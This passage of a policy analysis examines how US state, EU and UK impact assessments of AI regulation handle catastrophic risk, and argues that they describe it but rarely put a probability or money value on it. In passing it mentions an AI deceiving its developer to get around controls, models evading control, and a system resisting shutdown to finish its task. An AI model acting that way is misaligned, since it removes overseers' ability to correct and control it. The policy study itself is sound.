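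SB 53 uses casualty and damage thresholds to define which catastrophic risks developers must address, but it does not estimate how likely those risks are. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The same definition covers an incident that kills 51 people and one that causes human extinction.

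The figures do not put a value on lives either. According to BillTrack50's *NY S06953*, New York's original law also used $1 billion, but paired it with 100 deaths or serious injuries.

Supporters of SB 53 told legislators that its demands on large companies were minimal compared with what those companies were already doing voluntarily. If so, the law adds little cost, but it also prevents little harm in the short run, because the baseline already includes most of the precautions. Its main benefit would then be to stop companies from abandoning those precautions later. A cost-benefit analysis would have had to estimate how likely they were to do that and how much danger would follow.

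### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act became law on 19 December 2025 (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). The legislature replaced its text with an amended version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*). In the amended law's findings, the New York State Senate says it hopes developers will take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This resembles the reasoning behind a cost-benefit analysis, but nobody can judge what is proportional without some idea of how large the risks are.

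The amended law also makes large developers pay assessments to cover administrative costs, as BillTrack50 reports. Illinois charges fees for the same purpose, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. Because of such charges, a note on state spending can make a law appear to cost nothing. A cost-benefit analysis would still count the full cost, because society uses the same staff and equipment no matter who pays.

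Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The act has almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53. It also requires annual independent audits from 2028, the kind of measure that California dropped.

The bill's Senate sponsor filed the first amendment on 11 May 2026, and by 29 May the bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, which records each step up to 30 May, lists no request for a fiscal note, the official estimate of what a bill would cost the state. Even a fiscal note might have left out the cost of audits, probably among the law's more expensive requirements, because developers pay for them.

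The similarity of these laws makes it harder to assess each one separately. A developer that already publishes a safety framework in California can publish much the same one for Illinois, so the extra cost of the Illinois law is mostly the audits and faster incident reports, which are due within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The overlap also reduces the law's extra benefit. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% and California's law removes a tenth of it, analysts in Illinois should start from 0.009%. Starting from 0.01% would credit the Illinois law with protection that California's already provides.

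The laws may at least produce evidence for a better baseline. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of serious AI incidents starting in January 2027, and Illinois must publish its first by January 2029. Reports of near misses would be especially useful, but California's September amendments limited several categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, is reportable only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is an important kind of near miss that remains reportable, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

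The table compares the two federal proposals with the analyses of SB 53.

| Document | Stated harm | Monetised cost | Monetised benefit | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer checks, proposed January 2024 | Cyberattacks, data theft | $270,672 to $171.7 million a year | None | None (catastrophe not mentioned) |
| Reports by AI developers, proposed September 2024 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control | None (5,000 hours a year) | None | None (described in words) |
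| California legislature's analyses of SB 53, August and September 2025 | Engineered pandemic, disrupted infrastructure, loss of control | State spending only: $1.1 million in the first year, then $2 million a year, plus $2.5 million for CalCompute planning | None | None (described in words) |

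## What the EU asks of its assessments and what the AI Act assessment did

Unlike the American state laws, the EU's AI Act started with a full impact assessment, which the European Commission published with its proposal in April 2021. Officials estimated the cost of compliance, but in a draft table of benefits they marked the gain in safety "not quantifiable". The final Act's duties on the most powerful general-purpose models come closest to addressing catastrophe, but negotiators added them after the Commission had published the proposal and its assessment.

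### The Commission's guidance on uncertain effects

European Commission analysts work from guidelines, which contain the principles, and a toolbox, which explains the methods. The guidelines date from November 2021 and the toolbox from December 2025, according to the Commission's *Better regulation* page. The Commission lists 69 tools, including one on risk assessment and management. A separate chapter on methods covers how to quantify effects.

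That chapter of the European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2025) asks analysts to assess significant effects in numbers where possible, as well as in words. It acknowledges that most assessments combine monetary values, other units and description, because some effects, such as those on fundamental rights and biodiversity, have no obvious price.

The tool on uncertainty includes a worked example that resembles the chemical depot, in which analysts estimate how much damage an accident at a proposed chemical plant could do. They use the method that US agencies must apply to their largest rules, running a model thousands of times with a range of values for each uncertain input, such as the number of people nearby, the medical cost per person and the stock of flammable material. The damage is between €2 billion and €20 billion with 95% confidence, and the stock of flammable material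 accounts for 38% of the variance.

The example covers only the size of the disaster. The inputs the Commission names omit the probability of the accident, so the result is a loss rather than an expected loss. An analyst could add that probability as another uncertain input, with a range based on expert opinion, which the Commission accepts. Suppose an analyst did this for AI, kept the tenfold range for damage, and let the yearly probability range from one in a million to one in a thousand. If both ranges are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the probability accounts for about nine-tenths of the variance in the logarithm of the expected loss. Officials would then know to spend their research budget on estimating the probability rather than on refining the death toll.

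An official who prefers to leave low-probability catastrophes out of an assessment can cite another passage of the same tool, where the Commission warns against creating false confidence through "quantification at all costs". The Commission adds that sometimes the data are too few or the process too complex for a meaningful prediction. An AI catastrophe fits that description well. By contrast, the US budget office advised agencies in 2023 that an uncertain estimate is often more accurate than assuming an effect will not occur.

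The two positions are closer than they look, because the Commission also prefers a range to a single value. A range such as "between one in a million and one in a thousand" is unlikely to convey false confidence. But the Commission does not say how to decide when data are too few, so analysts can use its warning to justify leaving out almost any rare event.

When stakeholders disagree about the nature of a problem, the Commission suggests sensitivity auditing. This means examining a model's assumptions and how the question was framed, including choices that testing a range of values would not reveal. The method suits AI because some people consider catastrophe the main reason to regulate it, while others consider it a distraction from discrimination and faulty products. An auditor might ask why analysts had taken "safety" to mean the safety of individual products.

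EU analysts can also compare options without converting every effect into money. In multi-criteria analysis, they score each option on several criteria, weight the criteria and add up the results. Effects with no money value can then still influence the ranking, but a catastrophe may count no more than an ordinary harm. The Commission suggests starting with equal weights for each dimension. If economic, social and environmental effects each get a third, and safety is one of four equally weighted social criteria, safety has a weight of one-twelfth. If analysts score each criterion from 0 to 10, the safest option gains the same number of points whether it prevents a few minor injuries or human extinction. Analysts may use unequal weights if they can justify them with strong and transparent arguments, and they would need to do so to reflect the scale of a catastrophe.

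For effects expressed in money, the Commission recommends a discount rate of 3% a year after inflation, and asks for alternative calculations using rates at least one percentage point higher and lower. At 3%, a loss 100 years from now counts for about 5% of its size, compared with about 14% at 2% and about 2% at 4%. The Commission acknowledges the criticism that discounting over such long periods excludes future generations from today's decisions.

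In April 2026 the European Commission announced a revision of both the guidelines and the toolbox, though it wanted the new approach to apply at once. Analysts are to begin with a "matrix of key impacts", concentrate on those that are significant for the proposal, and give figures and statistics a prominent role "where available". The new approach could help if officials put catastrophe in the matrix at the start. But at that stage they could easily drop an improbable effect that has no figure, before anyone has calculated whether its size makes up for its improbability. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, debated the plans with the responsible commissioner in September. According to its *Better regulation does not mean deregulation* (2026), the EESC supported simpler rules but wanted stronger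 evidence and clearer safeguards.

### The dangers that officials described in 2021

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) lists six problems. The first two are risks to safety and security, and risks to fundamental rights. The other four are weak enforcement powers, legal uncertainty for businesses, mistrust that could slow AI development in Europe, and differing national rules.

The safety risks are mostly those of defective products. Developers may train a medical imaging device on data from one part of the population, causing it to misdiagnose patients from another. A self-driving car may encounter a situation that its image recognition cannot handle. Attackers may put stickers on a stop sign so that cars mistake it for a speed sign. Existing law covered these risks poorly because it dealt mainly with physical products that stay the same after sale. It did not cover most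 stand-alone software, or services such as AI-based transport and infrastructure management.

One example is closer to the fears about advanced AI. Officials imagined an industrial robot whose AI system maximises the pace of work in a workshop, and which damages property or hurts people in situations its designers had not foreseen. Researchers who worry about catastrophe describe a similar fault in far more capable systems, which pursue a badly specified goal at the expense of everything else. The Commission's example covers only harm in the workshop. The rest of the safety discussion is also about danger to patients, passengers, pedestrians and workers, and does not mention mass death.

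Officials did mention a loss of human control, but as something people might cause on purpose. They wrote that a developer or operator could use AI to manipulate human choices or "altogether disable human agency, control and intermediation". They also called AI a "general-purpose technology", an economists' term for an invention with uses across the economy. The term does not refer to the general-purpose models that the final Act covers.

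The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), the version a busy minister would read, does not mention catastrophe, extinction or loss of control. On the three-level scale, both the summary and the discussion of safety risks rate as "not mentioned".

The assessment's date, April 2021, is part of the explanation. ChatGPT was still a year and a half away, and the AI that officials could see in use sorted images and scored loan applications. But they also considered what AI might do later. The assessment quotes a McKinsey Global Institute forecast that AI could add about 1.2% a year to world economic growth until 2030. Officials also wrote that AI systems were increasingly acquiring the potential for complex tasks "far beyond human capacity", and listed this among the benefits. They could have considered the danger over the same decade.

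The percentages in the safety discussion measure concern. In a public consultation, 83% of respondents considered it important or very important that AI may endanger safety. Such a figure can justify looking into a risk, but it doesn't measure the size of the risk, since people can be right to worry about an event with a probability of one in a thousand and can also worry mistakenly about one that could never happen.

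Officials also excluded AI for exclusively military purposes, one route to catastrophe, because it falls under the EU's foreign and security policy. They included products with both civilian and military uses.

### Five options, all about applications

Officials compared five options, which they numbered 1, 2, 3, 3+ and 4:

- a voluntary label for AI products (option 1);
- separate rules for each sector (option 2);
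- compulsory requirements for high-risk applications (option 3);
- the same requirements, with voluntary codes of conduct for other applications (option 3+);
- compulsory requirements for all applications (option 4).

The Commission preferred option 3+ on the grounds that it offered proportionate safeguards at the lowest cost. "High risk" here is a legal category for certain uses of AI and is not defined by probability. Officials expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to fall into it.

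All the options except the voluntary label differ in which applications the rules cover. Regulating by application makes sense for a diagnostic tool, whose dangers depend on where a hospital uses it. It works less well for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since the danger exists before anyone has built an application. A firm might also train such a model without selling it for any high-risk use. The assessment had no option that regulated the models themselves, which an analyst concerned with low-probability catastrophe would have wanted to consider.

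### How officials calculated the costs

The Commission expected compliance with option 3+ to cost between €100 million and €500 million in total by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Verifying that systems meet the requirements could cost another 2–5% of that investment. If €500 million is 5% of the investment, the investment is €10 billion, so verification would add €200 million to €500 million and bring the upper estimate to about €1 billion.

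Three consultancies and research organisations, CEPS, ICF and Wavestone, prepared the supporting study for the assessment. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) multiplied the hours that firms would spend on each new duty by an hourly cost, as US officials did for the customer checks by cloud providers. They drew on the Standard Cost Model, which governments commonly use to estimate the cost of paperwork.

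Renda and colleagues applied this approach to five requirements: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. They added up the five costs to get a cost per product, extrapolated it to the whole market, and then included the cost of verification.

The total cost depends heavily on which products an analyst counts and how much of the work the analyst treats as baseline, since most developers already test their products and keep some records. If 5% to 15% of applications are high-risk, applying the cost per product to all applications makes the total between 7 and 20 times too high. The study gives a total that excludes business-as-usual costs and a separate calculation for a law that covers only high-risk AI, so anyone who quotes a figure from it has to check which case the figure describes.

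The EU's review body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, noticed that the Commission's figures differed from those in the study. The Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence* (2021) contains two opinions on the draft. The first, which followed a meeting in December 2020, was negative. The Board found the options vague and incomplete, and could not tell how large the costs were for the AI that the law would regulate. It also asked how officials could reliably identify high risks when AI systems are complex, unpredictable and continually changing.

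The second opinion, in March 2021, was positive, but the Board still complained that the draft did not justify its cost estimates or give their sources. It asked the Commission to explain where and why its figures differed from the study's. British officials later reused EU cost figures in their own AI assessment, so the quality of these estimates also mattered outside the EU.

### "Impossible to calculate"

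The Board attached the draft's tables of costs and benefits to its opinion. In these tables, meeting the requirements would cost a one-off €6,000 to €7,000 and a recurring €5,000 to €8,000 for each application, and verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500. Each member state would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff to supervise the rules.

The table of benefits has four rows and no figures. Officials described greater trust and legal certainty, and wider use of AI, as "not directly quantifiable", meaning that someone could in theory calculate the benefit with much more data or many assumptions. They classed "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "not quantifiable", which they defined as impossible to calculate.

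Officials gave the economic value of avoiding violations of fundamental rights as an example of something impossible to calculate. That is reasonable, since few people would know how to price an unfair trial. But it does not justify applying the label to safety, which officials had put in the same row. Governments have long counted the deaths and injuries that a safety rule might prevent, and many also give them a money value. The Commission itself includes loss of life in its model of a chemical accident. "Impossible" would have been much harder to defend if officials had given safety its own row. "Not directly quantifiable" would have been more accurate and would have encouraged someone to name the missing data.

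The Board did not object to the empty column in either of its opinions. It pressed the Commission on costs twice, and in its first opinion asked what success would look like, but it never asked for a figure for safety. The published summary also gives the benefits only in words, stating that the preferred option would "mitigate risks" to citizens' safety and rights.

The officials could have tried a break-even analysis with the figures they had. At an illustrative €10 million per statistical life, compliance costs of €100 million to €500 million equal the value of preventing 10 to 50 deaths. Including the upper estimate of verification costs raises the number to about 100. Readers can judge whether the law would prevent that many deaths in a union of some 450 million people, with AI in cars, hospitals and factories. The calculation leaves out any harm to innovation, which critics of the law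 would add, and any benefit to fundamental rights. Even so, it shows that preventing ordinary accidents might have been enough to justify the proposal's costs.

Including low-probability catastrophe would have strengthened the case for the proposed rules only if they reduced its probability. A law costing €500 million would break even by lowering the total probability of a disaster that kills a million people by 1 in 20,000. But requiring records about a medical device does little to prevent an engineered pandemic, so an analyst might have put the reduction from option 3+ close to zero. That estimate would have been useful in 2021 because ministers would have learned from it that none of the five options was aimed at that danger.

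### The same gap in the liability proposal

A year later, the Commission sent the Board a draft assessment of rules on liability for harm caused by AI. The rules would have made it easier for victims to prove their case in court, since they often cannot find out how an AI system harmed them. The Commission was preparing a separate revision of the Product Liability Directive at the same time.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is a positive opinion with reservations. In one reservation, the Board asked the Commission to better justify its conclusion that the benefits for businesses outweighed the costs, because the costs were quantified but the benefits were not, and because businesses themselves seemed to disagree.

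The Board's objection concerned legal certainty and less fragmented national law, not safety, but it would also apply to an assessment that justified an AI law by an unquantified reduction in the chance of catastrophe. The Board did not demand a figure, and a well-argued explanation might have satisfied it. But an official who merely asserts that avoiding catastrophe "clearly" outweighs the costs should expect the same question.

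The draft's tables show how selectively officials used assumptions. To estimate the gain to businesses, they took the share of the AI market that legal uncertainty might affect and assumed that the rules would raise its value by 5%, which gave €500 million to €1.1 billion. They based the 5% partly on a study of six products and services, including self-driving cars and robot lawnmowers, and applied it to every affected sector. The Commission's research centre also calculated that the rules would produce a total gain of €30 million to €54 million for robot vacuum cleaners.

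Officials were more cautious about estimating the benefits to people whom AI might harm. They did not estimate how much uncompensated harm the rules would put right, explaining that most of the technologies were not yet on the market and that no statistics on damage existed. They did estimate the gain to businesses in 2025, although the same technologies were not yet on the market. The last benefit in the table, "safer AI systems", has no amount beside it.

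To estimate costs without the missing statistics, they assumed that insurers would raise the part of their liability premiums due to AI by 15%, an increase of between €5.35 million and €16.1 million a year. Premiums are a sensible substitute when insurers can estimate future claims. They would be a poor guide to the cost of a catastrophe, because a company can pay no more than it owns, its insurer pays no more than the policy covers, and an extinction would leave nobody to make a claim.

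The Board also found that the draft took too little account of the AI Act, which should reduce the harm from AI and therefore the need for compensation. As with the overlapping laws in California and Illinois, the baseline for the second law should include the effect of the first. Officials cannot quantify that effect if the first law's assessment called its effect on safety impossible to calculate.

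### Duties that arrived after the assessment

The final AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", among other duties. Negotiators added these duties after 2021, so the Commission's assessment of its original proposal does not cover them. The €100 million to €500 million figure is the cost of rules for high-risk applications, so quoting it as the cost of the AI Act leaves out the rules on models.

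Parliament and the Council have promised to assess their own substantial amendments when they consider it appropriate and necessary. In its April 2026 plans, the Commission says that the Council has never done so, and that Parliament used to assess some amendments but no longer does. If that is right, the Council did not assess the systemic-risk duties. Parliament may have assessed them, because the Commission does not say when Parliament stopped or which amendments it assessed.

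An assessment at that point would have involved a different calculation from the one in 2021. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so total compliance costs could be modest even if each company spent a lot. The benefit would depend far more on rare, very large harms, because preventing them is one of the main reasons for regulating such models. The Commission gave negotiators no estimate of the probability of such harms, although an estimate would have mattered most for these rules.

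The Commission now wants the three institutions to agree on what counts as a substantial amendment. Whichever institution proposes one would estimate its costs or savings with a simple method and fill in a short template. The template would have room for benefits, but the method would not estimate them. The Commission's examples of substantial amendments are mostly about burdens, such as extending a law to small firms, adding reports or increasing public spending. An amendment that weakened a safety duty would save money and fit none of these examples. Under this system, the systemic-risk duties would probably have come with an estimate of developers' testing costs and a sentence on the purpose of the tests.

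### Simplification and the Digital Omnibus

Since 2025 the Commission has proposed omnibus packages that each amend several laws to reduce the burden on businesses. One of them, the Digital Omnibus, includes changes to the AI Act. The Commission used urgency procedures for several of its simplification proposals, and the European Ombudsman has made recommendations on how the Commission should support urgent proposals with evidence.

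Many recent proposals had little formal analysis. ClientEarth quotes a count of 62 that lacked an impact assessment. Of these, 25 had or were due to get a staff working document, a Commission paper that can contain some analysis, and the other 37 had neither document.

The Commission expects its 2025 simplification proposals, including the ten omnibus packages, to save businesses and public authorities at least €15 billion a year. This figure leaves out any protection that people lose, and US agencies are likely to make the same omission when they repeal a safety rule. For the AI Act, the 2021 draft table has no figure that could be used to estimate that loss, only the words "not quantifiable".

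The new minimum standard for the most urgent proposals would help only a little. The Commission must publish at least a definition of the problem, its chosen approach and an assessment of the key impacts, including a cost-benefit analysis and a check that the proposal is consistent with climate goals. Officials who urgently amend an AI law will therefore have to consider its effect on the climate, but not its effect on the chance of catastrophe unless they decide that this is a key impact.

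## What the UK asks of its assessments and what its 2023 AI assessment did

In March 2023 the UK government published an impact assessment of its plans to regulate AI. Officials wrote that advanced AI might cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and gave this danger as one reason for the government to act. But their estimate of the total benefits of acting included only the extra profit AI companies would make if people trusted their products more.

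### What the Treasury and the review body ask

UK officials follow the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on weighing costs, benefits and risks. It is compulsory for significant public spending, and departments should also use it to assess regulations. The current edition, the UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*, tells officials to consider tail risks "proportionately". It defines these as rare outcomes with extreme and disproportionate costs, and gives a pandemic as an example. It also warns that the usual ways of expressing uncertainty often fail to capture them. For example, officials may report a cost that nine out of ten similar projects stayed below, but that figure does not reflect a one-in-a-thousand disaster.

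The word "proportionately" leaves a lot to the analyst's judgement. The Treasury wants the effort to match a proposal's scale, cost, complexity and risk. A rule for a handful of AI developers might cost little but guard against an enormous loss, so an analyst could justify either a short analysis or a long one.

For benefits that have no money value, the Treasury suggests calculating a switching value (its term for a break-even figure) and asks officials to explain whether the benefit is likely to be worth that much. Officials may also calculate an expected value, though the Treasury admits estimating the probabilities is often "challenging and subjective".

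Two other rules make a catastrophe count for less. First, officials normally assess a regulation over ten years, so they would leave out a disaster in year 12. Departments can agree a longer period with the Treasury for some proposals, such as those on nuclear waste or climate change. Second, the Treasury defines social value as value to UK residents, who are less than 1% of the world's population. If officials count only UK deaths, the estimated benefit of preventing human extinction is about 120 times smaller than if they count everyone's.

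Climate policy also shows how the Treasury could help departments with AI. If a proposal's assessment period runs to 2040 or later, officials should consider at least two scenarios, 2°C and 4°C of warming. Standard AI scenarios would be useful in the same way, even without probabilities.

The Regulatory Policy Committee gives a lot of weight to costs to business. In *Data Use and Access Bill* (2024), its opinion on an assessment of new data protection rules, it rated the assessment fit for purpose because it could validate the yearly cost to business and because the section on small firms was sufficient. It gave this rating although it saw room for improvement in the wider analysis. An assessment with careful estimates of business costs might therefore pass even if it contained at most one sentence about catastrophe.

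### Extinction as an externality

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) alongside a white paper that opened a public consultation.

Officials began with the market failures that called for regulation. One was externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who neither make nor use a product. Today's AI causes some, such as widening inequality, mass targeting in warfare and emissions from training large models. Others would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which DSIT described as more general and capable systems that could work in any field requiring human-level intelligence. DSIT called AGI's effects "existential" and, in a footnote, defined existential risks as those that could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse.

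DSIT described two ways this could happen. Someone might program an AI to do something devastating, or might give it a beneficial goal that it then achieves in a destructive way. Its examples of unintended consequences included severe damage to the environment, excessive use of resources, and a system that resists being turned off because that would stop it finishing its task. DSIT added that AGI could bring large benefits to future generations, and concluded that it was "prudent and sensible" to build the capacity to regulate these risks.

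On the three-level scale, this clearly counts as "described in words". The two US federal proposals and the EU's 2021 assessment do not mention extinction. DSIT also explained, as an assessment must, why the market alone would not deal with the danger. A developer that takes a small risk of killing everyone keeps the profit if nothing goes wrong, and most of the people it puts at risk are not its customers.

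DSIT gave no probability, however. It wrote that many experts expected AGI at some point but disagreed widely about when, and it did not report the range of their forecasts. Even the range would have been useful, because DSIT assessed the plans over ten years. If most forecasters expected AGI after 2033, readers would have known that most of the danger lay outside that period.

### From "existential" to "medium"

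Officials compared three options with doing nothing:

- existing regulators follow a set of AI principles voluntarily (option 1);
- existing regulators have a legal duty to take the principles into account, and a central team supports them (option 2);
- a new AI regulator enforces requirements copied from the EU's draft AI Act (option 3).

Officials left existential risk out of the front-page summary, which lists damage to health, discrimination, and infringements of privacy and individual rights. In the chapter on current and future harms, they discussed chatbots, deepfakes, price-setting algorithms and TikTok's recommendations.

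The benefits table has rows for businesses and consumers but none for the third parties who would bear an externality. The only row that could include existential risk is a consumer benefit called "Reduced AI risks and harms", which officials rated low for option 1, medium for option 2 and high for option 3.

| | Option 1: voluntary principles | Option 2: duty on regulators | Option 3: new AI regulator |
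|---|---|---|---|
| Costs over ten years | £203.4 million | £387.0 million | £7,566.7 million |
| Monetised benefits | £35.9 million | £35.9 million | £56.7 million |
| Net present social value | -£167.6 million | -£351.1 million | -£7,510.1 million |
| Reduced AI risks and harms | Low | Medium | High |

Officials based these ratings on how likely regulators and businesses were to act, so Option 3 came out highest because its requirements are compulsory. That makes sense for biased recruitment software, but not for AGI. Elsewhere in the assessment, DSIT criticised the EU's draft because it predated ChatGPT and so could not deal with the issues ChatGPT raised. If that is right, Option 3, which copies the draft, is unlikely to offer "high" protection against much more capable systems. This is hard to see in the assessment because a single rating covers every harm, from a bad film recommendation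 to extinction.

All three options covered AI throughout the economy rather than targeting the few companies trying to build AGI, which is why option 3 was so expensive. DSIT estimated that complying with it would cost £561.6 million in 2023, of which £512.8 million would fall on businesses that merely use AI. A rule for only the most advanced developers would have avoided nearly all of that cost, and it was an obvious option to assess because the assessment included a page on existential risk.

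The central team in option 2 comes closest to the "prudent and sensible" preparation. Among other tasks, it would monitor AI risks across the economy and look ahead for new ones. DSIT assumed 50 staff at £106,000 each and added 10% in case this was too optimistic, which comes to £5.8 million a year. The total for option 2 therefore includes the cost of preparing for existential risk but not the benefit.

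### How officials put a price on trust

The monetised benefit comes from a chain of assumptions about customers. DSIT reasoned that regulation makes people trust AI more, so they buy more of it and AI companies make more profit:

yearly extra profit = rise in trust × share of perceived risk that regulation affects × effect on buying × AI revenue × profit margin

For options 1 and 2 in 2023, this gives

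0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million

The 0.05 is the rise in trust on a five-point scale, which DSIT estimated with the help of experts. DSIT used 40% because research identifies five kinds of risk that worry consumers, and it thought two of them were relevant to AI regulation. The 0.12 comes from a study of online shopping, and DSIT called it a weak assumption. For option 3, officials raised the 0.05 to 0.08 and kept the other inputs. A similar calculation for data sharing added about £0.1 million a year to each option. Over ten years the benefit comes to £35.9 million for options 1 and 2 and £56.7 million for option 3.

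A disaster could affect this benefit only by putting customers off. DSIT wrote that a "serious negative event" was more likely without good regulation, and that such an event could lead to boycotts and lasting damage to demand for AI. The formula has no term for its probability or for the people it would harm.

DSIT rated its confidence in each main assumption as green, amber or red. It rated seven red, and for four of those it wrote that there was no evidence to support the estimate. One of the four is that complying with option 1 or 2 would cost a business 10% of what it would spend under the EU's rules. Compliance accounts for more than half the total cost of option 2, so the headline result depends heavily on this assumption.

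The UK's 2023 AI assessment included the figures anyway, partly to show the intended method for quantifying the effects in a later version. It could have treated existential risk the same way, with a range of probabilities from experts and a red rating. Experts were instead asked how much each part of the regulations would change people's trust in AI.

### A number for discrimination

DSIT did try to put a money value on one ordinary harm. In a case study, officials quoted a 2018 estimate that workplace discrimination costs the UK economy £127 billion. They then supposed that AI causes 1% of it and that regulation would reduce the probability of a discriminatory outcome by 10%:

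£127 billion × 1% × 10% = £127 million

They rounded this to "roughly £100m". The calculation has the same form as the one for the chemical depot, but neither percentage comes from data.

Officials might reasonably make such assumptions about discrimination but not about extinction, because the £127 billion limits how wrong their discrimination estimate can be. Even if AI caused all workplace discrimination, cutting it by 10% would be worth £12.7 billion, or 100 times their figure. Estimates of the probability of extinction can differ by far more than that. This is a reason to publish a wide range rather than a single figure, but not to leave the risk out.

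Officials also left the discrimination figure out of the total, because the original report was no longer available online and they could not tell what period the £127 billion covered. The period could have changed the result for option 2. A one-off benefit of £100 million would reduce its net cost from about £351 million to £251 million. A benefit of £100 million every year for ten years would be worth more than £800 million after discounting, and would turn the net cost into a gain of nearly £500 million.

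### What the supporting study measured

The case study came from *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), which the government had commissioned from the economics consultancy Frontier Economics. The report compares two forms of regulation with no new rules. The consultants wrote that it was not yet possible to quantify the benefits of preventing harm. They warned that readers might be tempted to look only at the numbers, although a key benefit of regulation was described only in words. In a footnote they cited Elon Musk's 2017 warning that unregulated AI posed an "existential risk".

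Frontier Economics, the consultants, wanted to go further than most studies of regulation, which calculate only the cost of compliance. The annexes, *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, list what they hoped to add, including effects on small firms, consumer trust, market uncertainty and banned AI systems. All of these are effects on the market. In a model of the value of the AI market, a death affects the result only if it changes what people buy or invest in.

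Under this approach, closing more companies makes an option look worse, however dangerous their products are. DSIT assumed that option 3 would shut down 3.25% of AI companies, about 110 firms, because their products posed an unacceptable risk. It counted their lost profits, £483.7 million over ten years, as a cost, but put no money value on the harm their products would have done.

The research planned for the next version would not have filled the gap. Frontier Economics recommended further work on trust and trade in particular. DSIT expected that an experiment on how ranking and recommendation algorithms affect online shoppers' choices would produce better figures on harm.

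### The assumptions that officials tested

Officials tested how far their results depended on their assumptions by varying the number of businesses affected, the number of AI systems per business, the share of systems in the EU's high-risk category, and the growth in demand due to trust. They did not test how much harm each option would prevent.

Every option has a negative net present value in every test, including the most optimistic, but the results vary widely. The net present value of option 2 is between -£260.6 million and -£519.2 million, depending on how many businesses act. It falls to -£785.9 million if 33% of systems are high-risk instead of about 8%. The benefit from trust ranges from £4.2 million to £121.6 million for options 1 and 2.

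DSIT wrote that it prioritised direct effects because they were more certain to occur. An effect is direct if it follows immediately from the regulation, as the cost of reading the rules does. DSIT considered the reduction in harm under option 2 largely indirect, since regulators and then businesses would have to act first. Choosing which effects to test by how certain they are excludes low-probability catastrophes.

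DSIT officials argued for rejecting option 3 partly because its cost might turn out much higher than they had estimated. They could equally have argued for stricter rules because the harm might turn out much worse than expected. For the trust benefit, they concluded only that readers should take the qualitative analysis seriously.

### Why officials preferred option 2

If officials had considered only the monetary totals, they would have chosen to do nothing. Option 1 is the cheapest of the three ways of regulating. Option 2 costs £183.5 million more for the same monetised benefit, so the case for it depends entirely on benefits that officials described in words.

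The Treasury's current Green Book accepts that a proposal may be worthwhile even if its monetised costs exceed its monetised benefits. DSIT argued that option 2 offered the best balance between dealing with AI risks and limiting the burden on business. It scored the options against three objectives: growth, public trust (which included reducing key risks), and the UK's position as a global leader in AI. To track progress on harm, DSIT planned to measure the share of people who had experienced harm from AI and how serious they thought it was, but preventing a catastrophe would not change either measure.

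DSIT also valued option 2's flexibility. It wanted to "test and learn" by watching how the principles worked and proposing new laws where they failed. Officials accepted a delay between the appearance of a new risk and a law to deal with it, because they did not yet know enough to write good rules. The EU's experience with ChatGPT supports them, since it shows that a detailed law can miss the next important development.

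The argument is much weaker for existential risk. If a recruitment tool turns out to be biased, the government can change the law and compensate the victims, but it can't learn from an extinction. Testing and learning could still work if the central team spotted the danger early enough, from near misses or tests of new systems. But the assessment contains no estimate of how much warning the team would get or how quickly Parliament could respond.

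A switching value would have helped ministers judge the options. At an illustrative £2 million per statistical life, option 2 would break even if it prevented about 176 deaths over ten years, or if it lowered the total chance of an AI disaster that would kill a million people in the UK by about 1 in 5,700. Option 3's net cost is £7,159 million higher than option 2's, so it would have to prevent about 3,580 more deaths, or lower the chance of the same disaster by a further 1 in 280.

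These figures leave out discrimination, privacy violations and every other harm, so the required reduction in disaster risk is actually smaller. They also don't show that option 2 would achieve it. Option 2 puts no new legal duties on developers, so an analyst claiming a reduction of 1 in 5,700 would have to explain how advice to existing regulators would make an AI disaster less likely.

### The version that was meant to follow

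The 2023 document was a consultation-stage assessment, and DSIT promised better estimates in a final version. The space on the front page for the Regulatory Policy Committee's opinion is blank, so consultation respondents saw the figures without an independent rating. It is unclear whether the Committee published an opinion later.

It is also unclear whether DSIT ever completed the final version. DSIT planned to start the framework without legislation and to add the legal duty on regulators only if experience showed it was needed. The government could therefore put its principles into practice while the only estimates of their effects were ones it had called provisional.

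The government had until 18 March 2026 to publish a full report on AI and copyright, drawing on its consultation and an impact assessment, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). That work concerns the use of copyrighted material, including reform of the rules on text and data mining, not the safety of AI systems. A bill on AI safety would need its own assessment because it would be primary legislation. For that assessment, the government could start from DSIT's account of existential risk and use the 2026 Green Book's advice on switching values to do more than rate the risk "medium".

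## Why assessments leave the tail without a number

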